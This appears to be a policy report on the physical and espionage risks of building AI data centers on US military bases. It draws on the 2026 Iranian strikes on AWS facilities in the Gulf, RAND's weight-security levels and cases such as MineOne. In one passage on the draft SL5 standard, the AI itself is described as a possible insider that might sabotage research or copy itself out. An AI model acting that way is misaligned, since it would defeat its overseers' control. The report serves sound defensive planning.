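AWS divides its network into regions, each with at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers some distance apart. If one zone fails, the others should be able to take over. A region's zones are all within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them quickly, according to Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). This spacing protects customers from a fire or a failed substation, but a military that can reach one zone can usually reach the others.

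The first strike came at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, late afternoon in the Gulf. AWS said in a notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators. Early the next day a zone in Bahrain failed, which AWS at first attributed to a local power problem. Later that day it confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a building in Bahrain. The company listed structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to the dated copy of its notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The Intercept places the strikes three days after the war began, but 1 March is the more reliable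 date because Amazon wrote its notices during the outages.

Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, that gives more detail about the damage in the UAE. A direct hit on one building put 14 racks of servers out of action and affected five more, water got in, and the cooling failed. A second building suffered an indirect hit and a small fire, which does not quite match Amazon's public statement that drones struck two buildings directly. Nineteen racks are a tiny part of a large cloud data center. If the document is accurate, the loss of power and cooling probably did more to stop the service than the explosion.

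Two of AWS's three UAE zones were badly impaired. According to Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain, Triggers Power Disruption*, more than 109 AWS services failed or slowed, affecting three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day.

Amazon's Bahrain region fared worse because the attacks continued. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported that Amazon confirmed another disruption from drone activity in late March. In April the region lost a second zone and went completely offline. Early that month, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force behind the strikes, said it had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon data center in Bahrain. Bahrain confirmed a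 hit on Batelco, a telecommunications company that works with AWS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. The IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government denied this, but the Modern War Institute essay treats the strike as fact.

On 21 July the IRGC claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, but this is even less certain. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded when Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared, and Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) noted that nobody could verify the claim independently. In September, when Amazon explained the loss of the region, it mentioned only the damage from March and April. The region was already offline by July, so even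 a successful strike may have made little difference to customers.

Amazon kept lengthening its estimate of the repair time. On 2 March it expected restoring power in Bahrain to take at least a day. By the end of April it expected repairs to take several more months. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Work continued on the other two UAE zones, one of which had been operating normally just after the first strikes. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which republishes Amazon's status feed, still showed both regions as down in November. Amazon has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

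In the first days of March, the Associated Press reasonably described the disruption as localized and limited. Most customers moved elsewhere, many by restoring from backups. But customers who kept the only copy of their data in Bahrain lost it permanently, and companies that rented computing there had to find it elsewhere for at least nine months.

### Iran's reasons and the strike in Tehran

Iranian state television justified the March strikes by saying that the data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the IRGC also said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

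It is still unknown whether the buildings were used for military work. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military used AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, and that it did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Amazon also has cloud regions that only the Pentagon may use, so the most sensitive American work was probably not in the buildings Iran hit, though unclassified work or work for a Gulf ally may have been.

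Iran's stated reasons also changed over the year. The IRGC presented the April attack, one of seven operations against American and Israeli-linked sites, as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. By November the stated aim was economic. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reported that Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centers in the region if the United States struck Iran again. Keeping the Army's computing out of a data center on a base would not deter an enemy with that aim from attacking it.

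Many more sites have been threatened than attacked. On 11 March a news outlet affiliated with the IRGC listed 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. By CSIS's count, six belonged to IBM, five each to AWS and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle. Later in March the IRGC named 18 companies as potential targets, including the Emirati AI firm G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

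Rezaei's forecast looks exaggerated, though Iran could certainly do more damage. About six analysts CNN consulted expected wide, sustained attacks to seriously hurt the Gulf economies but not to paralyze global networks or crash the American economy, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*.

The Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah was also struck on 11 March, the day Iran's list appeared. The strike disrupted soldiers' pay and put the bank's online services out of action, at least temporarily. CSIS does not name the attacker. The obvious candidates are the United States and Israel, which were both at war with Iran, but this is an inference. The disruption to soldiers' pay was a visible military effect, and nobody has shown one for the attacks on Amazon. If the United States or Israel was responsible, the US government would also find it harder to argue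 that an enemy should not attack a bank's computers on an American base.

### What carries over to bases in the United States

The Gulf strikes are good evidence of how vulnerable data center buildings are. A data center in Texas needs power, cooling and dry halls just as one in Bahrain does, and a hit of similar size could close it for months. The Associated Press noted that operators of commercial data centers choose guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles. A base has more guards and a longer fence, but these would not help much against missiles either.

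The strikes are weaker evidence about how likely an attack is. Bahrain and the UAE are a few hundred kilometers at most from Iran, which has no weapon that can reach the continental United States. As far as anyone has disclosed, Amazon's buildings were ordinary commercial sites, so the strikes on them don't show whether being on a base attracts or deters an attacker. Iran did attack American bases in the same weeks, so the presence of American troops was not enough to deter it once the war had started.

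The UAE has American-made Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, but drones still reached Amazon's buildings. Most American bases have no comparable defenses. How much this matters depends on the type of weapon, because each type has different owners and would probably be used in a different kind of crisis.

#### Long-range ballistic and hypersonic missiles

Russia, China and North Korea have ballistic missiles that can reach the continental United States, almost all of them armed with nuclear warheads. A state would be very unlikely to fire one at a data center unless a nuclear war had begun or seemed imminent, and in a nuclear war the building's design would hardly matter.

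A long-range missile with a conventional warhead is a more realistic danger to a particular building. In its 2024 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon said that China might be exploring conventional missiles of intercontinental range. It has also estimated the range of China's DF-27 missile at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, which is enough to reach Alaska. The Air Force's Alaskan parcels would therefore come within range of such weapons before Fort Hood or Fort Bragg. Even then, an attack would require a war with China in which Beijing had already decided to strike American soil. Beijing would have another strong reason for restraint, because American officers watching the launch could not be sure that the warhead was conventional.

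Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight, which makes their path hard to predict. Russia and China have them. Russia's Avangard is a nuclear weapon with intercontinental range, but most of the others have shorter ranges.

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for stopping long-range missiles, 40 in Alaska and four in California. They protect the whole country, including its bases, but the government built the system to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. It could not stop a large one from Russia or China. The interceptors also hit their targets in space, so they cannot stop a hypersonic weapon gliding through the atmosphere.

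President Trump's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, is supposed to fill these gaps. When he announced its design in May 2025, he said it would cost $175 billion and be working by the end of his term in January 2029. That month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop one or two missiles from a country like North Korea would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. A lease signed now will outlast the 2029 deadline, so Golden Dome may eventually protect the data center, but this is too uncertain to assume when assessing a site today.

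#### Cruise missiles from ships and aircraft

Cruise missiles fly low and steer toward their target, so ground radars tend to detect them late. Russia is the main concern, since it can fire long-range cruise missiles from bombers and submarines and has used many with conventional warheads against Ukraine. China has fewer ways to bring such missiles within range of the American mainland, but its navy is growing.

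Unlike an intercontinental missile, a conventional cruise missile could plausibly destroy one complex without looking like the start of a nuclear attack, although some Russian cruise missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. It would still be an open attack by one nuclear power on another's territory. Such an attack would most likely come during a war already under way in Europe or the western Pacific, if Russia or China wanted to slow American reinforcements or retaliate for strikes on its own territory. Joint Base Lewis-McChord and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst are close to the coast and probably more exposed than Dugway or Fort Bliss, which are far inland.

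The United States relies mainly on radar warning and fighter aircraft to defend its territory against cruise missiles. Only the Washington area has permanent ground-based air defenses against them, so a typical base has none.

Fort Bliss is home to Army units that operate Patriot and THAAD, but those units train there and deploy abroad. Keeping their equipment in a motor pool does not protect the site the way a loaded battery on alert around El Paso would. In a major war, they would probably be among the first to leave. If the Army wants to claim air defense as an advantage of the site, it should be able to name the unit that would stay behind to guard the data center.

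#### Small drones launched from nearby

Attacking with drones smuggled into the target's country requires less military power than other forms of attack and is less limited by distance. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used small, cheap drones, brought into Russia by truck, to attack several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said that it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of about 20 aircraft hit and about 10 destroyed. The destroyed aircraft included bombers that Russia can no longer build.

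The operation is an imperfect model for an attack on a data center. Ukraine said it had prepared for a year and a half, and it was already fighting for its survival. Small drones also carry much less explosive than the one-way attack drones that Iran fires over long distances, and a parked bomber full of fuel is more fragile than a concrete hall. A similar attack on a data center might therefore cause an outage of a few days, not the months that Amazon lost. But many more attackers could attempt it. China, Russia, Iran or a terrorist group might manage it. It could happen in a crisis well short of war, and a government could deny responsibility.

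American bases have already had trouble with drones that only flew overhead. Unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023, and the authorities never publicly identified the operators. General Gregory Guillot, who heads US Northern Command, told the Senate in February 2025 that the military had recorded 350 drone detections over about 100 installations in the previous year.

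Part of the difficulty was legal. Section 130i of Title 10 lets the military jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten certain "covered" facilities, and for years the list was limited to particular missions, such as nuclear weapons, missile defense and major test ranges. Dugway qualifies as a major test range, but an ordinary garrison might not have been covered. Guillot asked Congress to extend the power to all bases. The Pentagon publicized guidance in January 2026 that gave commanders more freedom to act beyond the fence line and let the service secretaries decide which facilities to cover.

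It is unclear how the statute applies to a leased data center. It concerns facilities that serve military missions, which is easier to argue for a hall with Army computing than for a purely commercial complex outside a redrawn base fence. The base commander needs to know before an incident whether the law allows bringing down a drone that threatens only the lessee's building, since federal law bars private owners, including the lessee, from shooting down or jamming drones. A base has an advantage over a business park if the commander's authority and equipment cover the leased plot.

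That equipment is harder to use near a city. In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration abruptly closed the airspace over El Paso and reopened it within hours. Press reports traced the closure to a dispute over the use of a counter-drone laser near Fort Bliss. The planned data center would be at the edge of the same base, close to homes, where a falling drone or signal jamming could affect people outside. A drone launched from a nearby street would have almost no distance to cover. A site deep inside the base would give defenders more time to respond and more empty land around the data center.

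Small drones deserve most of the attention in site planning because they are the most likely of the three threats in peacetime and the one that a base commander and a lessee can do something about.

### Would a rival attack in order to stop an AI project?

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers during a war that had started for other reasons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state might attack a data center because of the AI inside it. If they are right, a base that hosts the training of a leading model could become a target before any war began.

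They argue that a country that first built AI far beyond human ability might be able to overpower every other country, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals could not accept either outcome, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. Each side would know that the others could do this, so it would hesitate to race ahead. The three call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already describes relations between the major powers.

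*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. This is broadly right for the United States, which has no deployed system that protects its domestic bases from them. The Gulf strikes suggest that the claim is too narrow, because much slower and cheaper drones were enough. But the paper's theory also depends on attackers being willing to accept the consequences of destroying a data center.

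Critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) mostly doubt that states would be willing to attack. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND (2025) question the comparison with nuclear deterrence and worry about escalation. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, based on its own guess about how far a rival's research had got. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute focuses on the risk that, if the trigger is the point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly, rivals may recognize it too late to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat can still deter without a precise trigger.

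The critics have the stronger argument about missile strikes on American soil. A government that wanted to delay an American AI project could try hacking or sabotage at far lower risk, and *Superintelligence Strategy* puts those methods before bombing. The Gulf strikes are not a test of the theory, because Iran was retaliating and no one has suggested that Amazon was training a frontier model there.

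If the theory is partly true, however, a base is an awkward place for such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Dugway would fit that advice better than Fort Bliss. But on any base, an attack meant only to delay one company's work could more easily grow into a war with the United States.

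### Hardening, burial, dispersal and spare capacity

The Gulf states have had to think about protecting data centers sooner than anyone else. Nets and jammers are among the cheaper protections, and interceptors and underground halls are among the expensive ones, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). G42 and the Saudi company Humain have said they plan to harden their infrastructure but have given no details. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who before the war opposed building American AI data centers in the Gulf, told EnterpriseAM that the many ways to harden a data center are expensive.

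Hardening can mean nets and screens, stronger roofs and walls, or more distance between buildings. It is probably worth the money against small drones. Amazon's experience suggests that designers should also plan for what follows a hit, with fire compartments that keep water out of neighboring halls and separate power and cooling for each hall. None of these measures would stop a large missile. The "hardened" campus that the Army prefers in its November request follows an intelligence standard for protecting secrets, not one for surviving an explosion.

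Interceptors protect more but need trained crews, radars and a constant supply of ammunition. If the lessee pays for them, the project becomes less profitable. If the Army pays, taxpayers subsidize the protection of a commercial building, and the promise of no upfront cost seems incomplete.

**Burial** offers the best physical protection, and the UAE was considering it in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, with a similar increase in cost, and that replacing the chips would be very difficult. The power plant and the equipment that releases heat would also have to stay largely above ground. Burial looks unrealistic for a 3-gigawatt complex. It might be justified for a small hall that handles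 the Army's most important work, if the Army could explain why that work had to be done on the base.

Spreading data centers across many sites reduces what an attacker can gain from each strike. The UAE is considering whether to replace a planned 5-gigawatt campus on a 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi with a network of data centers across the country, according to a Reuters report cited by EnterpriseAM. The first gigawatt, already under construction, would stay where it is. By contrast, the plan for Fort Bliss puts up to 3 gigawatts in one place, and the Air Force's minimum of 100 megawatts also favors large sites. Developers have good commercial reasons to build large sites, since training a large model is easier when the chips are close together.

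The distance between sites matters a great deal. Spreading buildings over several parcels on one base, as the layout at Edwards would allow, helps against a few drones or a single missile, but not if all the parcels depend on the same power plant. Even separate zones were not enough in Bahrain, where Amazon acknowledged that the damage exceeded what its backup design could withstand.

**Spare capacity elsewhere** is the protection with the best evidence. In the Gulf, it allowed Careem to recover quickly, while customers without it suffered permanent losses. A copy in a distant data center costs much less than a concrete roof, and it works equally well after a missile strike, a fire or a flood.

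Spare capacity protects the computing work but does not protect the technicians, the soldiers nearby or the building, which insurance may not cover. CSIS suggests that the US government could consider providing backup insurance if companies cannot insure themselves against acts of war, which would move more of the risk of these projects to the public. Spare parts also shorten repairs. EnterpriseAM lists them among the Gulf's options, and shortages caused by the worldwide building boom and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have delayed construction there. An American base would not depend on the strait, but it would compete with other buyers for the same transformers.

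A sensible plan for the bases on offer would combine distant backup sites for all important work, drone defenses with the legal authority and range to cover the plot, and buildings designed so that losing one hall doesn't disable the others. The Army should apply the strictest version of these measures to its own share of the computing at Fort Bliss and Dugway. It could require a second site more than a few hundred kilometers away, on a different power grid, and practice moving the work there before relying on the first site.

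## Spying on the data center, and on the base through it

Foreign intelligence services spy on the US military and on AI companies even in peacetime, while a missile strike on an American base would take a war or something close to one. A data center on a base gives spies new opportunities to steal data from its computers and to use its building, workers and equipment to watch the base.

### What a spy would want from the computers

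Anyone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but weights have leaked. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Neither involved breaking into a data center. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had supplied for early testing.

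Thefts of customers' data from cloud companies are much better documented. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China read emails that senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, kept in Microsoft's cloud. The hackers forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key, so they did not need to be near a Microsoft building.

The Army's share of the computing at Fort Bliss and Dugway would attract spies even if all the data there were unclassified. An enemy who copied a model that picks out targets could practice deceiving it. Even without reading the Army's data, a spy might learn something from how much computing the Army used and when.

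Spies can also take some of an AI company's most valuable knowledge without breaking into the data center. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six Chinese firms of doing this on a huge scale since at least late 2024, using ordinary subscriptions, cloud providers and resellers that hide who is asking. Research know-how leaks even more easily. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Most AI researchers work in offices far from the data center, so putting it on a base does little to prevent such leaks.

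### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from a 2024 RAND study. Researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

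| Level | Attackers the system should stop | What RAND expects at the data center itself |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | A cloud provider's ordinary data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, entry only with authorization, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent searches for intruders and unauthorized devices |
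| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards and sensors, a record of all access, no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still more guards, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and most of the measures don't involve guards. At SL3 a company sharply limits who can reach the weights and through what software. At SL4 it isolates the machines that store them and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, so this limit could help a great deal. A one-terabyte file would take about 116 days to leave at 100 kilobytes a second. But while some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate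 work. At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that are serving customers.

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 could not be reached with existing products and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies. The evidence for the upper levels is weaker than for the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on stopping the most capable states ranged from believing that SL3 measures would be enough to believing that no system would be much of an obstacle.

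### A draft standard for the highest level

A nonprofit group called the SL5 Task Force has since tried to turn the top level into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They could work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using a state's infrastructure and access it had built up over decades. The draft is mainly concerned with attacks on an AI company close to automating its own research, because a rival state would have strong reasons to steal that capability or to stop it.

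The attacker in this threat model may recruit insiders, tamper with supplies, break in, hack the network or pick up stray electronic signals from the machines. The draft also treats the AI itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. It leaves specific measures against this to later versions.

The proposed defense starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The model weights stay in "enclaves" on that network, each inside a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media. The rooms follow the intelligence community's building rules for classified work and are shielded to keep signals from leaking out. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest internal clearance, including a vendor's technician, needs a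 continuous escort.

The isolated campus the Army prefers in its November request could meet many of the draft's physical requirements from the start. But a model on a completely isolated network can't answer customers over the internet, so the campus would suit government work or an AI company's internal research better than an ordinary cloud business. The lessee would need enough customers willing to pay for isolation.

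Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough against this attacker without government help. The government could grant clearances to people who do classified work on the campus, but workers do not get clearances just because their employer leases government land.

### How secure the leading companies are now

Outsiders have to estimate how secure AI companies are, since the companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, though it notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure and made progress toward another. If that is right, a leading state could probably steal a top model's weights if it made a serious effort.

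The companies' own plans broadly fit this estimate. According to another newsletter essay, *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, Google DeepMind recommends protections between SL2 and SL4 depending on a model's abilities, and reserves SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. The essay describes DeepMind's plan as lacking any details that would make it credible. Anthropic claims to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, which is a narrower claim than being protected against the best ones. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target the company, and aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic has also begun two more ambitious security research projects. It redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to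 avoid helping attackers.

On the day in April 2026 when Anthropic began releasing its Mythos Preview model to selected users, an unauthorized group reached the model through access that the company had given to an outside contractor. Physical barriers would not have fixed this weakness. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the group was able to use the model, which is less serious than taking its weights.

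### What the base's guards add

Seven of RAND's 38 routes involve unauthorized physical access, such as planting a device, slipping past the entry controls or breaking in with weapons. A base makes most of these harder because it already has armed patrols, and a small group of intruders would have to get past people trained to fight. The draft SL5 standard requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. Military police a mile away could meet those deadlines more easily than a county sheriff could.

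However, they would need orders to do so. If the service moves the fence to leave the data center outside it, as the Air Force intends where feasible, the lessee's guards would probably be first to respond. Being on a base also does not guarantee much distance from the public. Empty land around a building makes it harder to collect stray signals from a parked van, but the Fort Bliss plot is along the fence line and close to homes.

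The guards add almost no protection against theft over the network, because a gate guard cannot notice someone abroad using a stolen password. They add only a little against insiders, who are allowed in. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he was building AI companies in China. Searching his bag at the gate would not have prevented this. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* recounts that a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

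RAND warns that strength in one area of security does not make up for gaps in another. An AI company that serves the same model from ten other data centers therefore gains little by guarding an eleventh copy with soldiers. The base protects more if the company keeps an unreleased model only at that site and has already fixed its network security. But this is also the sort of model that a rival state might most want to destroy.

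### Watching the base from the data center

A data center is useful for watching a base only if it shows foreign intelligence services something they can't already see by satellite or by driving past the gate. At Fort Bliss, people in the nearby houses can already see much of what a camera on the leased plot would show. A permanent view could be much more useful at Edwards, where it might take in the flight line and its B-21 bombers, and at Dugway, whose remoteness has kept most observers away.

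#### Builders, technicians and vendors

Construction is the easiest time for a foreign intelligence service to get someone onto the base. A project of this size needs thousands of workers, most of them from subcontractors that are on site for only part of the job. The service could place an agent among them, or bribe or blackmail someone already there. Over several months that person could learn how the gates work, when patrols pass and which units are busy. He could also hide a device in a wall before the crew closed it.

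In 1985 the State Department stopped work on its new embassy building in Moscow after inspectors found that Soviet builders had planted listening devices throughout the structure, some of them in concrete cast off-site. The building stood unfinished for years. This precedent matters mainly for the halls that the Army itself would use, since a microphone in a commercial computing hall would mostly record fan noise. There is no public case of a foreign intelligence service using an American data center's construction crew to watch a base, but the method is old and cheap, and the idea is plausible.

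Once the site is running, there are far fewer workers, but they stay longer and enter more sensitive rooms. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), no general federal rule requires clearances or background checks for people with access to AI data centers, though rules for federal cloud systems cover some of them. The base's entry checks may fill part of the gap if workers have to pass through its gates.

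Many of the visitors work for neither the lessee nor the base. Manufacturers send technicians to service generators, chillers and batteries, and often keep a remote connection to diagnose faults from their own offices. A spy who hacked the manufacturer could use that connection to look at door records, camera pictures or power readings without visiting the site. In a similar attack in 2013, criminals used a refrigeration contractor's login to get into the retailer Target's network and stole about 40 million payment card numbers. It is not publicly known whether any state has used this method to watch a military base.

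#### Microsoft's engineers in China

The best-documented failure of remote maintenance concerns the Pentagon's own cloud. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. The engineers had no direct access, so they explained what needed doing and "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, entered the commands. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the department's grades for sensitive but unclassified material.

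The escorts, cleared Americans who formally controlled every action, often knew much less about the software than the engineers they were supposed to supervise, so they might not have recognized a harmful command. Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors had followed government rules, and that its engineers abroad could not reach customer data directly. No public evidence has emerged that anyone in China used the arrangement to spy. ProPublica exposed an opportunity to spy that had lasted for years, and senior officials said they had not known about it.

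Within days Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the department's cloud contracts. In August he sent the company a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit of the program, including the code the Chinese engineers had submitted. The department then barred cloud vendors from using people in adversary countries on its systems and required escorts to have the technical skill to understand the work. In December 2025 Congress added a ban covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to the annual defense policy law.

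These changes protect the Pentagon's cloud systems, but they may not cover a technician abroad who adjusts the cooling in a commercial hall next door, or the support staff of another tenant in the same complex. For a leased data center, the Army would have to ask about every company with a remote connection to the site, even those that never handle military data. An escort is useful only if they can tell what the visitor is doing, and this is just as true when the visitor is an air-conditioning engineer walking through the building.

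#### Cameras and phones

Cameras on a data center's walls may record vehicles on a road it shares with the base. Over several weeks, the number plates and times could show when a unit works late or prepares to leave. The lessee has an innocent reason to keep the footage, and a hacker who got into the camera system would not need to install anything.

Adversaries can track people through their phones by buying location data that apps collect and brokers sell. In a letter that Senator Wyden's office (2026) published in May, members of Congress from both parties quoted US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, as confirming "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using such data to target or surveil its personnel. According to the letter, journalists obtained a free sample of location data from an American broker in 2024 and found 12,313 devices that seemed to spend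 time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany.

This evidence is strong, but it is a weak argument against a data center, because the soldiers' phones reveal their movements with or without one. The workers' phones would mostly add information about the workers, which could still help a foreign intelligence service find someone to recruit. The cameras are a greater concern because the project would install them.

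#### Power and network data

If the lessee supplies the base with emergency power, someone will have to measure how much the base uses, perhaps building by building. A sudden rise at a headquarters late at night might reveal activity there, and the lessee's staff or a hacker might see it before any announcement. State hackers have reached systems of this type. American Security Project notes that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, although the US government thinks the group's broader aim was to prepare for disruption.

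Network traffic can also reveal activity, because encryption hides the contents of messages between the Army's computers and its units but not necessarily their number or timing. If the Army's use of its reserved chips tripled overnight, the building's operators would probably notice from the power and cooling alone.

Nobody has publicly documented a foreign intelligence service learning about an American base from a data center's meters. Meter readings would also be ambiguous, since hot afternoons raise electricity use too. They would be most useful for confirming what a service had already learned from other sources.

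#### Signals equipment and the MineOne case

A data center would also be a good hiding place for equipment that intercepts a base's radio signals. Weak signals are easier to pick up from nearby, and a few extra devices would not stand out among thousands of machines and the legitimate antennas on the roof. In 2022 CNN reported an FBI finding that Huawei equipment on cell towers near bases in the Midwest could capture and disrupt military communications. Huawei denied that its equipment could do this, and no one has shown publicly that it did.

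The closest precedent for the present leases is a cryptocurrency mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming. In June 2022 MineOne, a company ultimately controlled by Chinese nationals, bought 12.06 acres within one mile of F.E. Warren Air Force Base, home to Minuteman III nuclear missiles. It filled the site with specialized computers and did not notify the government beforehand, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). Officials investigated after a tip from the public. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Microsoft, whose nearby data center supported the Pentagon, had warned the government about the mine in August 2022 but acknowledged having no direct sign of malicious activity.

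On 13 May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the site (*Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads*, Federal Register, 2024). He gave two connected reasons: the site was close to a strategic missile base, and it held specialized equipment, some of it foreign-made, that was "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". MineOne had 90 days to remove its equipment and improvements and 120 days to sell the land. In the meantime, the company could not enter the site or connect to its machines except to carry out the order, and officials could inspect its premises, records and networks.

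Biden did not accuse MineOne of spying, and the government has published no evidence that it did. By law, a president needs only credible evidence that a foreign buyer "might" act in a way that threatens national security, and the government can keep that evidence secret. MineOne is therefore a documented case of the government finding a risk unacceptable, not of espionage.

In 2024 the government decided that no agreement with the owner could make a large computing site a mile from a base safe enough. Since 2025 it has been inviting much larger sites onto bases, which is awkward for supporters of these leases. The difference is supposed to be who controls the sites. Carlyle and CyrusOne are American companies, and the military will be their landlord. But much of the equipment at these sites will also come from abroad. American Security Project lists circuit boards, optical parts and cooling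 technology that American firms buy from Chinese suppliers, and someone could tamper with such parts before they arrive. American ownership makes hidden equipment less likely but does not rule it out.

### How the government reviews foreign purchases near bases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examined MineOne, is a Treasury-led group of federal agencies that includes the Defense Department. For most of its history, it could act only when a foreigner gained control of an American business. A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, extended its authority to purchases and leases of land near sensitive military sites, even if no business changes hands.

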